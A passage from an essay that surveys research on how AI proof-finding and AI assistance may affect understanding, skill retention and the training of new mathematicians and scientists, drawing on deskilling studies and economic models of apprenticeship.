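Still, Gowers thinks mathematicians lie along a spectrum. Some mainly want to understand, and solve problems as a means to that, while others mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps. He counts himself among those the declaration might seem to call "wrong", though he agrees that mathematics is in crisis. He says Jacob Tsimerman, who also didn't sign, has a very similar attitude. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it.

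Gowers is probably right about mathematicians' motives, which makes it less certain that they will keep digesting results. Once machines can solve everything, people who valued understanding as a way of solving problems will have less use for it, though those who want it for its own sake will still want it. But what other people need from mathematicians doesn't depend on those motives. If Cohn is right that people can use knowledge well only when they understand it, somebody will still have to digest the results.

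In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) recalls a smaller loss. He used to go to the library for one book and find a more interesting one beside it on the shelf, until online search put an end to that. The comparison would suit someone who only wanted a particular answer, but the medalists see the discoveries made along the way as the main reason for searching.

### Does anybody need to understand the proof?

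Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but doubts that it requires people to understand each proof. In the same pair of responses at Proofs and Prompts, he argues that standards have always changed, from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation to computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. Nguyen compares this to satellite navigation, which lets anybody find a position that once took great expertise to work out.

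The Riemann hypothesis supports him up to a point. For decades mathematicians have proved theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". All of those became unconditional in November, without anyone having to understand Alpöge's proof. But people can't yet take a method from the proof and use it on another problem.

Nguyen's example of the finite simple groups is weaker. No single person holds that whole proof in mind, but the people who wrote its parts understood them, whereas large parts of Alpöge's proof may never have had a human reader. Engineers also understand satellite navigation. Nguyen shows that understanding can be selective and shared among many people, which Cohn also accepts, but not that nobody needs it.

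He does make a good point that a flood of machine proofs may force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding. Somebody would have to do this anyway in the invented field with 200 proofs a year.

### Could machines do the explaining?

Doğan asks why we should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them. This is the most serious objection to the idea that people will have a third job, because AI might do that job instead. Cohn's complaint about slop applies to current models, and the difference in style that Ding measured between AI and human papers could shrink with the next release. One machine's proof was already clear enough for Vakil and his colleagues to learn from it how to handle a general case.

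Explanation may be harder to automate than proof. Lean can check a million attempted proofs, but only a reader can judge whether an explanation worked, and readers differ, as Thurston's topologists and analysts did. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) says that a good proof also shows readers which steps are crucial and which are routine. Even so, a model that adapted its explanation to each reader could do better than any paper written for everyone.

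Even then, readers would still have work to do. Cohn insists that nobody can understand something deeply by passively taking in an explanation, however skilled the teacher. People have to question the ideas and reconstruct them. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Andrew Ng (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Bonn who opposes the use of language models, wants to redefine the job of mathematicians as human understanding of mathematics, rather than treat that understanding as something that comes with proving theorems.

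In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt imagines that superintelligent AIs have filled a library with every possible proof, so mathematicians can't write new ones. He thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and start exploring, and says his own job "wouldn’t even change at all".

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI has raised productivity in math by only about 50%, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Doing math still includes thinking of theorems, writing things down and reorganising them until they are clear, and AI remains bad at some of this. It also includes understanding the result, which limits the speed however good AI gets, although dynomight thinks a person could go a lot faster than today before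 reaching that limit.

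## Whether people can judge work they no longer do

Posing questions, checking answers and explaining results all take judgment, and many researchers believe they acquired theirs by doing research. Tao compares working on problems to exercise. The effort teaches a mathematician something, he says in The Straits Times, and AI that solves the problems is like "machines that can lift weights for you at the gym". Applied to the strong form of the two-role claim, this worry becomes an argument in four steps:

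1. Judging research takes tacit knowledge, skill that people have but can't fully put into words.
2. People gain tacit knowledge by doing research.
3. People who stop doing research lose it, and people who never start don't gain it.
4. People who only pose questions and check answers will therefore get worse at both.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that if researchers in experimental science hand whole projects to machines, there will eventually be no human experts left who can question a machine's surprising result. Society might accept losing the ability to drive in exchange for safer roads, but the paper treats scientific ability as too important to give up.

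### Polanyi on tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how. Polanyi also worked out the rule that cyclists follow to stay upright. They steer towards the side they are falling to, in a curve whose sharpness is proportional to their tilt divided by the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner to ride.

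Laboratory science depends on the same kind of knowledge. In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. Everyone who built a working copy had been in touch with somebody who already had one, and the people who had one did not always know which details mattered.

The laser example shows that doing the work depends on tacit knowledge, but the argument also requires that judging it does. Some judging doesn't, since Lean's kernel can check a proof and a script can look up references without any tacit knowledge. But machines are taking over those checks, leaving people with the ones that are hard to write down. One example is catching the wrong formula in Schwartz's physics paper, which at first fooled even Schwartz. For these checks, the first step of the argument is convincing,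 although the evidence consists mostly of cases like this one.

Polanyi's examples weaken the second step. In one, a medical student watches a radiologist discuss chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs. After some weeks of listening and looking at new cases, the student begins to see the lungs and the signs of disease in them. This tacit knowledge comes from practice, but the practice consists of judging images alongside an expert. People might likewise learn to judge proofs by judging many of them, as long as somebody can tell them when they were wrong.

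### Bainbridge's control rooms

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar division of labour in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable. They then ask a person to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge explained why this job is harder than it sounds:

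- People remember best what they use often, so an operator who only watches loses the skill and knowledge needed to run the plant.
- The operator has to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when running the plant takes the most skill.
- Even a motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
- The computer weighs more information, and decides faster, than the operator can follow, so the operator can only ask whether the outcome looks acceptable.

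Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants might be relying on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, experience the next generation would lack. Research is in the same position in 2026. Schwartz, Buzzard and the mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof all learned their subjects without AI, so their success at catching mistakes doesn't show that people trained with AI could do the same.

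Later studies of office work support parts of this. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool stopped paying close attention, deferred to it and stopped improving. It also cites a study of an accounting firm where automated software eroded the accountants' expertise in tasks they were still responsible for.

The comparison with control rooms is limited because an operator may have only seconds to act, while a referee can take a month, consult colleagues and relearn a forgotten technique. Forgetting is therefore less dangerous in research than in a control room, unless the referee no longer knows enough to notice that something needs checking.

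### The sociologist who passed for a physicist

Collins also gives a good reason to doubt that people must do a kind of work to judge it. He and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish *contributory* expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from *interactional* expertise, the ability to talk about that work as fluently as the people who do it. A person gains interactional expertise by spending a long time with those people.

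Collins had spent some 30 years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, but had done none of their physics. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered the same seven questions in words, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins's.

If this generalises, the conductor in Sontag's comparison has to understand the players but doesn't have to be able to play. Much scientific judgment already works this way, since referees and funding panels regularly assess projects they couldn't carry out themselves. Barry Barish led LIGO, the project that first detected gravitational waves, after a career in particle physics.

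But Barish had spent decades doing other experiments, and Collins and Evans count that background as a kind of expertise. The seven-question test was also easier than a referee's job, because Collins had to explain what physicists understood, not find a mistake in a new analysis or say which detector to build next. He had also learned the subject from people who were doing it. Collins and Evans accept that a field's way of talking depends on having contributors, and it would presumably decline if nobody did the research.

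So a field seems to need members who do research in order to have tacit knowledge, but others, like Collins, can acquire that knowledge without doing research themselves. In the strong form of the two-role claim, no person does the research. People might then learn from AI systems as Collins learned from physicists, but whether anyone could become an expert that way is an open question.

### Colonoscopies after AI

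The most direct evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. This search is closer to checking than to most kinds of doing, because the main risk is overlooking something.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they used AI in only some procedures, and the rate in the 648 colonoscopies without it was 22.4%. The study did not assign procedures at random, so a change in the patients, the season or the workload could explain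 some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after they start using AI.

A Norwegian trial reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, for 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The figures are the share in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

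| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a change. This group was also still learning, which might have hidden a loss of skill.

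The result for the experienced doctors is firmer. It is compatible with a fall of at most 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, which is smaller than the 31% fall in the Polish study. But AI never improved these doctors' results, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case it couldn't have eroded their skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures during the same weeks, while the Norwegians had stopped. The decline may therefore come from a habit of relaxed attention that fades when doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital whose system breaks down, but less so for researchers, who will probably use AI on most days and work without it on a few.

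Training with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with it scored better on quality measures when they later worked independently, but the study included only six doctors.

### Learning with the answer available

Experiments on beginners give clearer results, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

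The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill a checker needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned this skill by running into more errors and fixing them alone.

They then watched screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used it:

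| Use of the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

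People who had the AI check their work over and over learned the least and were also the slowest. Those who asked only about concepts did about as well as people without AI. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what people remembered a month later.

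Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of self-selection by assigning nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no technology, according to Knowledge at Wharton. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly but scored 17% worse on a later test without AI. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems but did no better or worse on the test than students who had practised without technology.

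Even a few minutes of AI help can lower people's performance when they go back to working alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults 11 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then three more without help. In the larger of their two fraction experiments, the AI group solved 71% of the last three and the others 77%. Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People are unlikely to forget fractions in ten minutes, so this experiment probably measures willingness to make an effort more than skill. Losing that willingness would also matter for people who check work.

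Two studies of law give a more mixed picture. In Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, about 100 law students summarised legal materials, half of the students using AI, and then all wrote an analysis without it. Those who had used AI wrote better analyses, perhaps only because they had better summaries to work from. When all the students later used AI to revise, weak drafts tended to improve and some strong ones got worse.

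The other study, by David Autor and colleagues, lasted three months and included 133 patent lawyers in 11 firms, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). AI improved the drafting of both junior and senior lawyers while they had it. Yao reports that in a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers beat colleagues who had never had the tool. The juniors were no better on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. Autor and colleagues suspect that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others, and that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can gain lasting skill from AI.

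*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, a plan in the AEA RCT Registry, has lawyers both write drafts and critique existing ones. Few experiments do this, and the argument about tacit knowledge depends on it. An ideal test would take trained researchers, have half of them stop doing research and only review it for a year or two, and then give everyone results with planted mistakes to find.

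The trials give good support to half of the third step, that beginners who let AI do the work learn less, at least in the short run. The other half, that experts lose skills they already have, rests mainly on the Polish study, and the Norwegian study counts against it. Some uses of AI, such as asking for hints, explanations and concepts, kept learning intact, but only Bastani and colleagues assigned one of these uses at random.

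### How working scientists check AI's code

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, come closest to studying researchers at work. In summer 2025 they asked scientists who write code, most of them at American universities, to describe one task they had done with AI and how they decided the result was acceptable. Of 527 accounts, 53% mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% review by another person.

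Experienced and inexperienced programmers reported making much the same checks, but the less experienced trusted the AI more than themselves, while the more experienced trusted themselves more. People were more confident in their checking when they trusted the tool more and when they thought they could do the task well alone. Their confidence had no reliable connection with which checks they had made.

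If experts make the same checks as beginners but catch more mistakes, they must notice things in the output that beginners miss, as the tacit-knowledge argument predicts. But O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether anyone's code was correct, so their survey can't show that experts do catch more. It does show that scientists would have few other safeguards if their own judgment declined.

Similarly, an earlier survey of 319 knowledge workers in many occupations found that those who trusted AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that this doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. People may also sensibly put less effort into tasks that AI does well.

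Researchers disagree about how AI will affect their expertise. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software* (2026), a survey of software-engineering researchers, one respondent calls AI "a great helper if and only if you already have a fundamental understanding", and another worries that young researchers will lose depth. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) is more hopeful, based on a pilot project in which AI agents wrote and evaluated exam questions. It argues that directing agents gives researchers new skills, such as writing precise specifications and anticipating how a system might fail, much as bioinformatics created a new kind of biologist in the 1990s. That may well be true, but the paper also lists subject expertise among the skills needed to direct agents, and directing agents is not an obvious way to acquire it.

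### Why Go and chess players improved

Human players improved after machines overtook them at chess and then at Go. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human play had changed little in 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo.

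Players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody had played before. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points.

To check whether players had only memorised the program's moves, Shin and colleagues looked at situations where memory would help little. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, though by then almost every game had reached a position the players had never seen. Players' replies to opponents who had departed from the program's line improved as well. The study compares different periods and has no control group, but the timing and these tests make it likely that players learned something general from the machines.

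Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with computers raised chess players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Weaker players gained most, and players at world-champion level did not gain.

These players never stopped playing, which is the main difference from the future that the strong form describes. A chess computer replaces the opponent, and the player still has to find the moves. Tournaments ban computers, so anyone who let a program choose every move in training would lose. Audiences also want to watch people play, while a journal, a hospital or a drug company wants a correct result and may not care who found it. Players also got quick, reliable feedback, because the program could score any move. Mathematicians using Lean get similar feedback on correctness, but a biologist may wait months to learn whether a judgment was right.

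Competitive programming shows what the ban on computers may contribute. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website with no effective control on AI use, and identified those who had also reached the finals of two international competitions held under supervision without AI. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

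Among users who had not reached those finals, stronger traces were associated with slightly smaller rating gains, by about 18 points or 6% of the average gain. The finalists showed no significant difference. University competition finalists who had started after AI coding tools appeared, and whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern, solved slightly more problems in the AI-free final. The effect was about 0.16 problems on an average of 4.8 and was borderline statistically significant.

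Yao thinks that qualifying rounds without AI keep out people who let AI practise for them, and that those who get through have used it to practise better. But the competitions may only have selected people who would have worked hard anyway, without changing anybody's habits.

The games therefore show that people can improve alongside much stronger machines if they keep doing the work, but not what happens to people who only watch and judge. Some researchers want scientists to keep doing the work too. Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026), in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, describe a "craftsmanship" laboratory in astronomy, whose main product is scientists rather than papers. It uses AI as a tutor and accepts slower research. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends that students run experiments and reproduce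 known results even when a model has already predicted the outcome.

Bainbridge proposed much the same for control rooms. Operators would run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A mathematician could spend a morning each week proving theorems that a machine has already proved, if an employer will pay for the time.

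## How new researchers would be trained

An established researcher can keep a skill by working without AI now and then, but a beginner has to learn the skill first. Universities have paid beginners to learn partly because their practice produced useful work.

### The starter problem

A doctoral student in mathematics often begins with a modest problem the supervisor has picked, such as extending a known theorem to a slightly wider class of objects. The supervisor thinks the problem can probably be solved and has some idea how, but doesn't have time to work on it. The student gets stuck, reads, asks for help, tries something else and after a year or so writes a paper. By then the student is a better mathematician, and the supervisor has a small theorem that may be useful in a larger project.

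When a student spends a year proving a small theorem, the theorem's value to others helps justify the training. A language model can now often produce a decent result within an hour, so a supervisor who wants the theorem doesn't need the student to prove it. The student can still learn from the problem, but nobody else gains much from that year of work.

In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a conversation between two mathematicians, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University describes the traditional five-year doctorate as about two years of courses, reading and exams, two years of research, and nine months of writing up a proof in complete detail. AI speeds up the research and the writing most, and students are most useful to their supervisors during those years.

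Laboratory sciences are less exposed for now, because students' bench work still has to be done by hand. But many beginners in those fields also write code and analyse data, which machines do well. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the same worry about training future heads of laboratories and chief clinicians.

### Apprentices who pay with their work

Economists have studied the same exchange in law firms and other businesses. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano explains why firms need beginners to bring in revenue while they learn. A firm that pays to teach skills useful to any employer, such as reading contracts, may lose the trained employee to a rival. The economist Gary Becker identified this problem, and law firms get around it by billing clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review.

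Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), add AI to a model of this arrangement. They assume that apprentices can't pay for training in advance and can't simply promise to pay later. Apprentices therefore pay by working for less than their work is worth, which gives the master a reason to prolong the training. AI raises the minimum an apprentice must know for their work to have any value, but it also lets a well-trained person do more.

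In a much simpler version with invented numbers, a supervisor spends 100 hours a year on a student for five years. The table shows the value of the student's results, measured as the hours the supervisor would have needed to get them without the student.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total | Less 500 hours of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 60 | 120 | 180 | 220 | 600 | +100 |
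| AI does the easier work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 220 | 400 | −100 |
| AI also doubles what advanced students can do | 0 | 0 | 0 | 360 | 440 | 800 | +300 |

In the second row, the supervisor would save time by not having a student. In the third row, students are more useful than ever, although for three years they produce nothing the machine couldn't produce.

Garicano and Rayo divide the output of a fully trained graduate by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. They prove that if this ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it. For example, if the novice's work is worth $100 an hour, training is safe when the graduate's is worth $300 but may not be when it is worth $200.

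The ratio is hard to estimate in mathematics. If a graduate's job is to find proofs, the ratio may soon be impossible to calculate, because no novice and perhaps no graduate will outperform AI. If people specialise in posing questions and checking answers, the important comparison is between trained people and machines at those two tasks. Training would then become less viable as machines improved at either.

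The model fits universities only loosely. Doctoral students also teach, grants and universities pay their stipends, and many professors would supervise even if they lost time by doing it. If starter problems lost their practical value, departments might not close right away, but funders may start to ask what the stipends are for.

Rayo discusses possible remedies in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Trainees could agree to work for lower pay after they finish, or governments could offer grants and loans. Rayo would prefer that universities teach general principles so well that graduates are skilled enough to be useful from the start. This makes sense for law firms but helps less in research, where the university is the employer and would have to pay for the extra teaching itself.

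### Whom beginners learn from

Training can get worse even if no beginner loses a training place. In the model in Ide (2025), *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert, does routine tasks and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Machines can do some of the routine tasks. Novices want to work for the most skilled experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so the most they can offer is to work for nothing.

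In this model, knowledge spreads because the best experts each train several novices. When machines take over more of the routine tasks, output rises at once, but the best experts need fewer novices. Suppose a leading mathematician used to take four students and now takes two. The other two train under less able supervisors, learn less and later pass on less to their own students. Growth slows, and Ide shows that the loss to later generations can outweigh the immediate gain.

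But if AI saves experts enough supervision time, they may take on more novices than before, which would spread knowledge faster. Technologies that create new work for novices also help. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI looks more like displacement, but admits that there is little direct evidence of novices moving to weaker mentors.

The assumption that novices end up exactly as good as their mentors is crude, since many students surpass their supervisors and learn from one another, and they might also learn from AI. Ide's argument is still a good reason to be wary of judging training by the number of doctoral places alone.

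nescio13 (an academic blogger), in *On the future of the PhD and organizing intelligence* (nescio13, 2026), sees the concentration of students around a few powerful supervisors as the problem. These supervisors and their funders pick the next generation's winners from above. According to nescio13, AI companies have now beaten universities at this hierarchical way of working, because they have far more money. nescio13 has no firm plan for replacing it, and companies could have won simply because of the money. But the objection does show that Ide's model takes for granted that everybody can tell who the best experts are.

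### Knowledge collapse

The most pessimistic of the three models is about what people stop learning when they get good advice. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision takes both general knowledge, which a whole community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. Investors, for example, need to understand shares and bonds and know how much risk they can bear. People usually learn both kinds of knowledge at once. Their effort adds a little to the shared knowledge, but they ignore this benefit to others when deciding how hard to study.

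AI agents then offer advice about each person's situation. Each person can sensibly study less and still make better decisions, so everybody gains at first. But each person now adds less to the community's stock of knowledge, and as that stock shrinks, studying becomes less worthwhile, so people study even less. If people cut their effort readily enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Welfare is therefore highest when AI is only moderately accurate.

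According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, the best policy would begin with a temporary moratorium on AI agents, until people had rebuilt the stock of knowledge. It would then permanently cap the accuracy of the agents' advice.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in this model are identical and that generations never overlap, so there are no elders to pass on what they know. This is a serious omission, but training can still suffer in Ide's model, where generations do overlap.

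*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) adds that the collapse depends on how readily people cut their effort, which nobody has measured, and that the proposed cap is politically infeasible. It also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. That assumption looks weak after a year in which machines proved hundreds of new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider an extension in which AI generates some knowledge without people. The stock of knowledge then shrinks but doesn't disappear, as long as the machine's data are not a perfect substitute for human effort.

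For mathematics, much depends on whether a theorem that nobody understands counts as part of the stock of general knowledge. Kontorovich thinks mathematics is valuable only insofar as it exists in people's brains. In the model, too, general knowledge matters because it helps people learn, and a proof nobody has read can't do that. Machine proofs therefore only partly answer the objection until somebody understands them.

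The one evidence-based reason for concern is a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. This is evidence that people are contributing less to a shared stock of knowledge, but not evidence of a collapse. Everyone in this argument favours pooling human knowledge better, which always raises welfare in the model. Mathematicians have made a similar proposal in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which recommends connected, curated repositories of mathematics and publication formats that make room for exposition.

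### Why no laboratory can solve this alone

In the earlier example, a supervisor loses 100 hours by training a student. Suppose that over a career the student will be worth 1,000 hours to the field by refereeing, explaining results and training others, and that 50 research groups share this benefit equally. The field gains far more than it loses, but the supervisor's group gets back only 20 of its 100 hours. Every group would do better to automate the work and hire somebody trained by another group, but if they all do that, there will be nobody to hire.

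*AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) describes the training of researchers as a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it and that too few people usually offer to pay for. Gireeja Ranade, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that society needs a great many students of mathematics and the sciences to maintain its intellectual culture, and that it has to attract them. Even a society that needed only its greatest mathematicians would have to train tens of thousands of students to find them, much as professional basketball depends on school and neighbourhood teams.

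Ranade never reached the International Mathematical Olympiad, but recalls being allowed to spend years on hard problems as a teenager because mathematics was a "safe" subject that led to a solid job. If it stops being safe, even students who love it may choose something else. Universities might also decide that one mathematician with AI can do the work of five or ten, and shrink their departments.

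Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematical expertise to a fire department, which a town maintains for emergencies. Nobody knows which expertise will be needed, and it takes years to build. They also point out that many mathematics posts are funded by endowments that universities generally can't spend on anything else, which gives the profession some protection.

### Whether people will still pay for experts

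Kontorovich doubts that anyone needs to organise a rescue, and considers in turn whether people will still pay for mathematical expertise, what employers will look for, and what students should therefore learn. For the sake of argument, Kontorovich accepts that AI alone can solve any problem that a person and AI can solve together. Koberda, a mathematician at the University of Virginia, extends this assumption to posing the next questions and explaining the answers. Kontorovich also allows that all outside funding for human research might vanish.

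The case for continued demand then rests on three premises:

1. People who can think deeply have richer lives, though not necessarily more money.
2. Studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to think deeply.
3. Most people who want to learn deep mathematics want to learn it from other people.

If these hold, students will pay to learn from human experts, so universities, or whatever replaces them, will have to keep training new experts.

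The third premise has the most evidence behind it. Kontorovich points to children's dislike of remote lessons during the pandemic and to the failure of mass online courses. But reactions to video calls are a poor guide to how people would feel about a patient machine tutor, and Koberda thinks a future AI might make people feel better understood than most humans do. Koberda also questions the second premise, asking why anyone would choose mathematics, with all its frustration, when there might be other ways to learn to think. Kontorovich treats the first premise as an axiom.

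Even if all three are true, they give little guidance on how many people to train. Someone who studies mathematics for a richer life might be content with an undergraduate degree. A society could meet that demand with a few hundred professors and still lose most of the people Ranade wants to train.

The two also disagree about what happens if universities make mistakes. Kontorovich expects universities that keep investing in mathematics to do better than those that don't, and the others to eventually copy them. Koberda worries that this could take decades, long enough to break the chain of people learning directly from other people. Koberda has the stronger case, because a department that has lost its experts can't easily rebuild from books.

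### What the thesis used to prove

Any new training scheme also needs evidence that it has worked. Koberda's *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) starts from the premise that a strong thesis used to be good evidence that its author had technical ability, persistence and judgment. Now a reader can't tell how much human work lies behind a proof, even when the student didn't use AI.

Koberda would train students for "intellectual agency", which includes choosing questions, recognising bad arguments, rejecting poor suggestions from people and machines, and knowing when to ask for help. Koberda distinguishes this agency from a manager's ability to direct people or machines. It depends on understanding the mathematics in depth, so on this view a doctorate that taught only how to ask questions and check answers would fail to teach either skill.

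### Problems without AI

The simplest proposal follows from Tao's comparison of problem-solving to lifting weights. Students would solve some problems without AI, even if a machine has already solved them, because they need the practice. Koberda proposes separate independent and AI-assisted modes of training, so that students know which skills they have to build themselves before handing work to AI.

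Kontorovich has no objection to using AI to solve an open problem, but thinks that asking it for homework answers defeats the purpose of the homework. Kontorovich thinks students can still ask it for extra practice problems or for an explanation of something in a lecture. Kontorovich opposes spending course time on teaching prompting, because students will pick it up anyway.

Koberda suggests that students try to reconstruct an argument alone a few days after AI has helped them with it. This trains checking, because they find out which steps they only thought they understood. The experiments on hints and ready-made answers partly support this approach. The exercise does much less to teach students to pose questions, since somebody else normally chooses the problem. It also raises the question of funding again, because these solutions are useful only to the student.

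### Talking about mathematics

Etingof and Gerovitch want oral exams alongside supervised written tests, as well as more faculty-led seminars, live mentoring and explanation at the blackboard. An oral exam mainly tests what a student understands, and it contributes to training through the preparation it requires.

Koberda and Kontorovich build their third stage around that preparation. Since employers will want people who understand difficult mathematics and can explain it aloud, students should learn a lot of mathematics and take friendly but demanding questions. Kontorovich advises explaining a theorem at a blackboard without notes while other students ask the questions a checker would, such as why a condition is necessary, what happens in a particular example and where the proof might break. Answering them is also practice in digestion.

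Kontorovich says that it is easy to tell in a weekly meeting when a student has copied an AI answer without thinking it through, because the student hasn't considered basic questions about it. This is one supervisor's experience, and the method depends on having time to ask those questions. Koberda warns that oral assessment can favour confident people and native speakers.

The October summit report from Harvard CMSA, a mathematics research centre, acknowledges that some of its recommended changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. It would be harder to ask faculty for more supervision if AI makes that work less rewarding for them.

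### A laboratory with AI in it

The proposal that comes closest to restoring the old exchange is a small research group that works with AI under a faculty leader. Etingof and Gerovitch describe how it would run:

1. The group meets to discuss ideas, and the students take notes.
2. The leader asks an AI system to respond to the notes.
3. The group studies and checks the response, with different students taking different parts.
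4. Members write up the resulting ideas in a shared document and keep revising it with comments from one another, the leader and AI.

The first step gives students practice at posing questions, and the third at checking answers. Their work is also useful again, because somebody has to examine what the machine produced. Etingof and Gerovitch would judge the group both by its mathematics and by how much its members grow, and they think it could work for students from high school to doctoral level.

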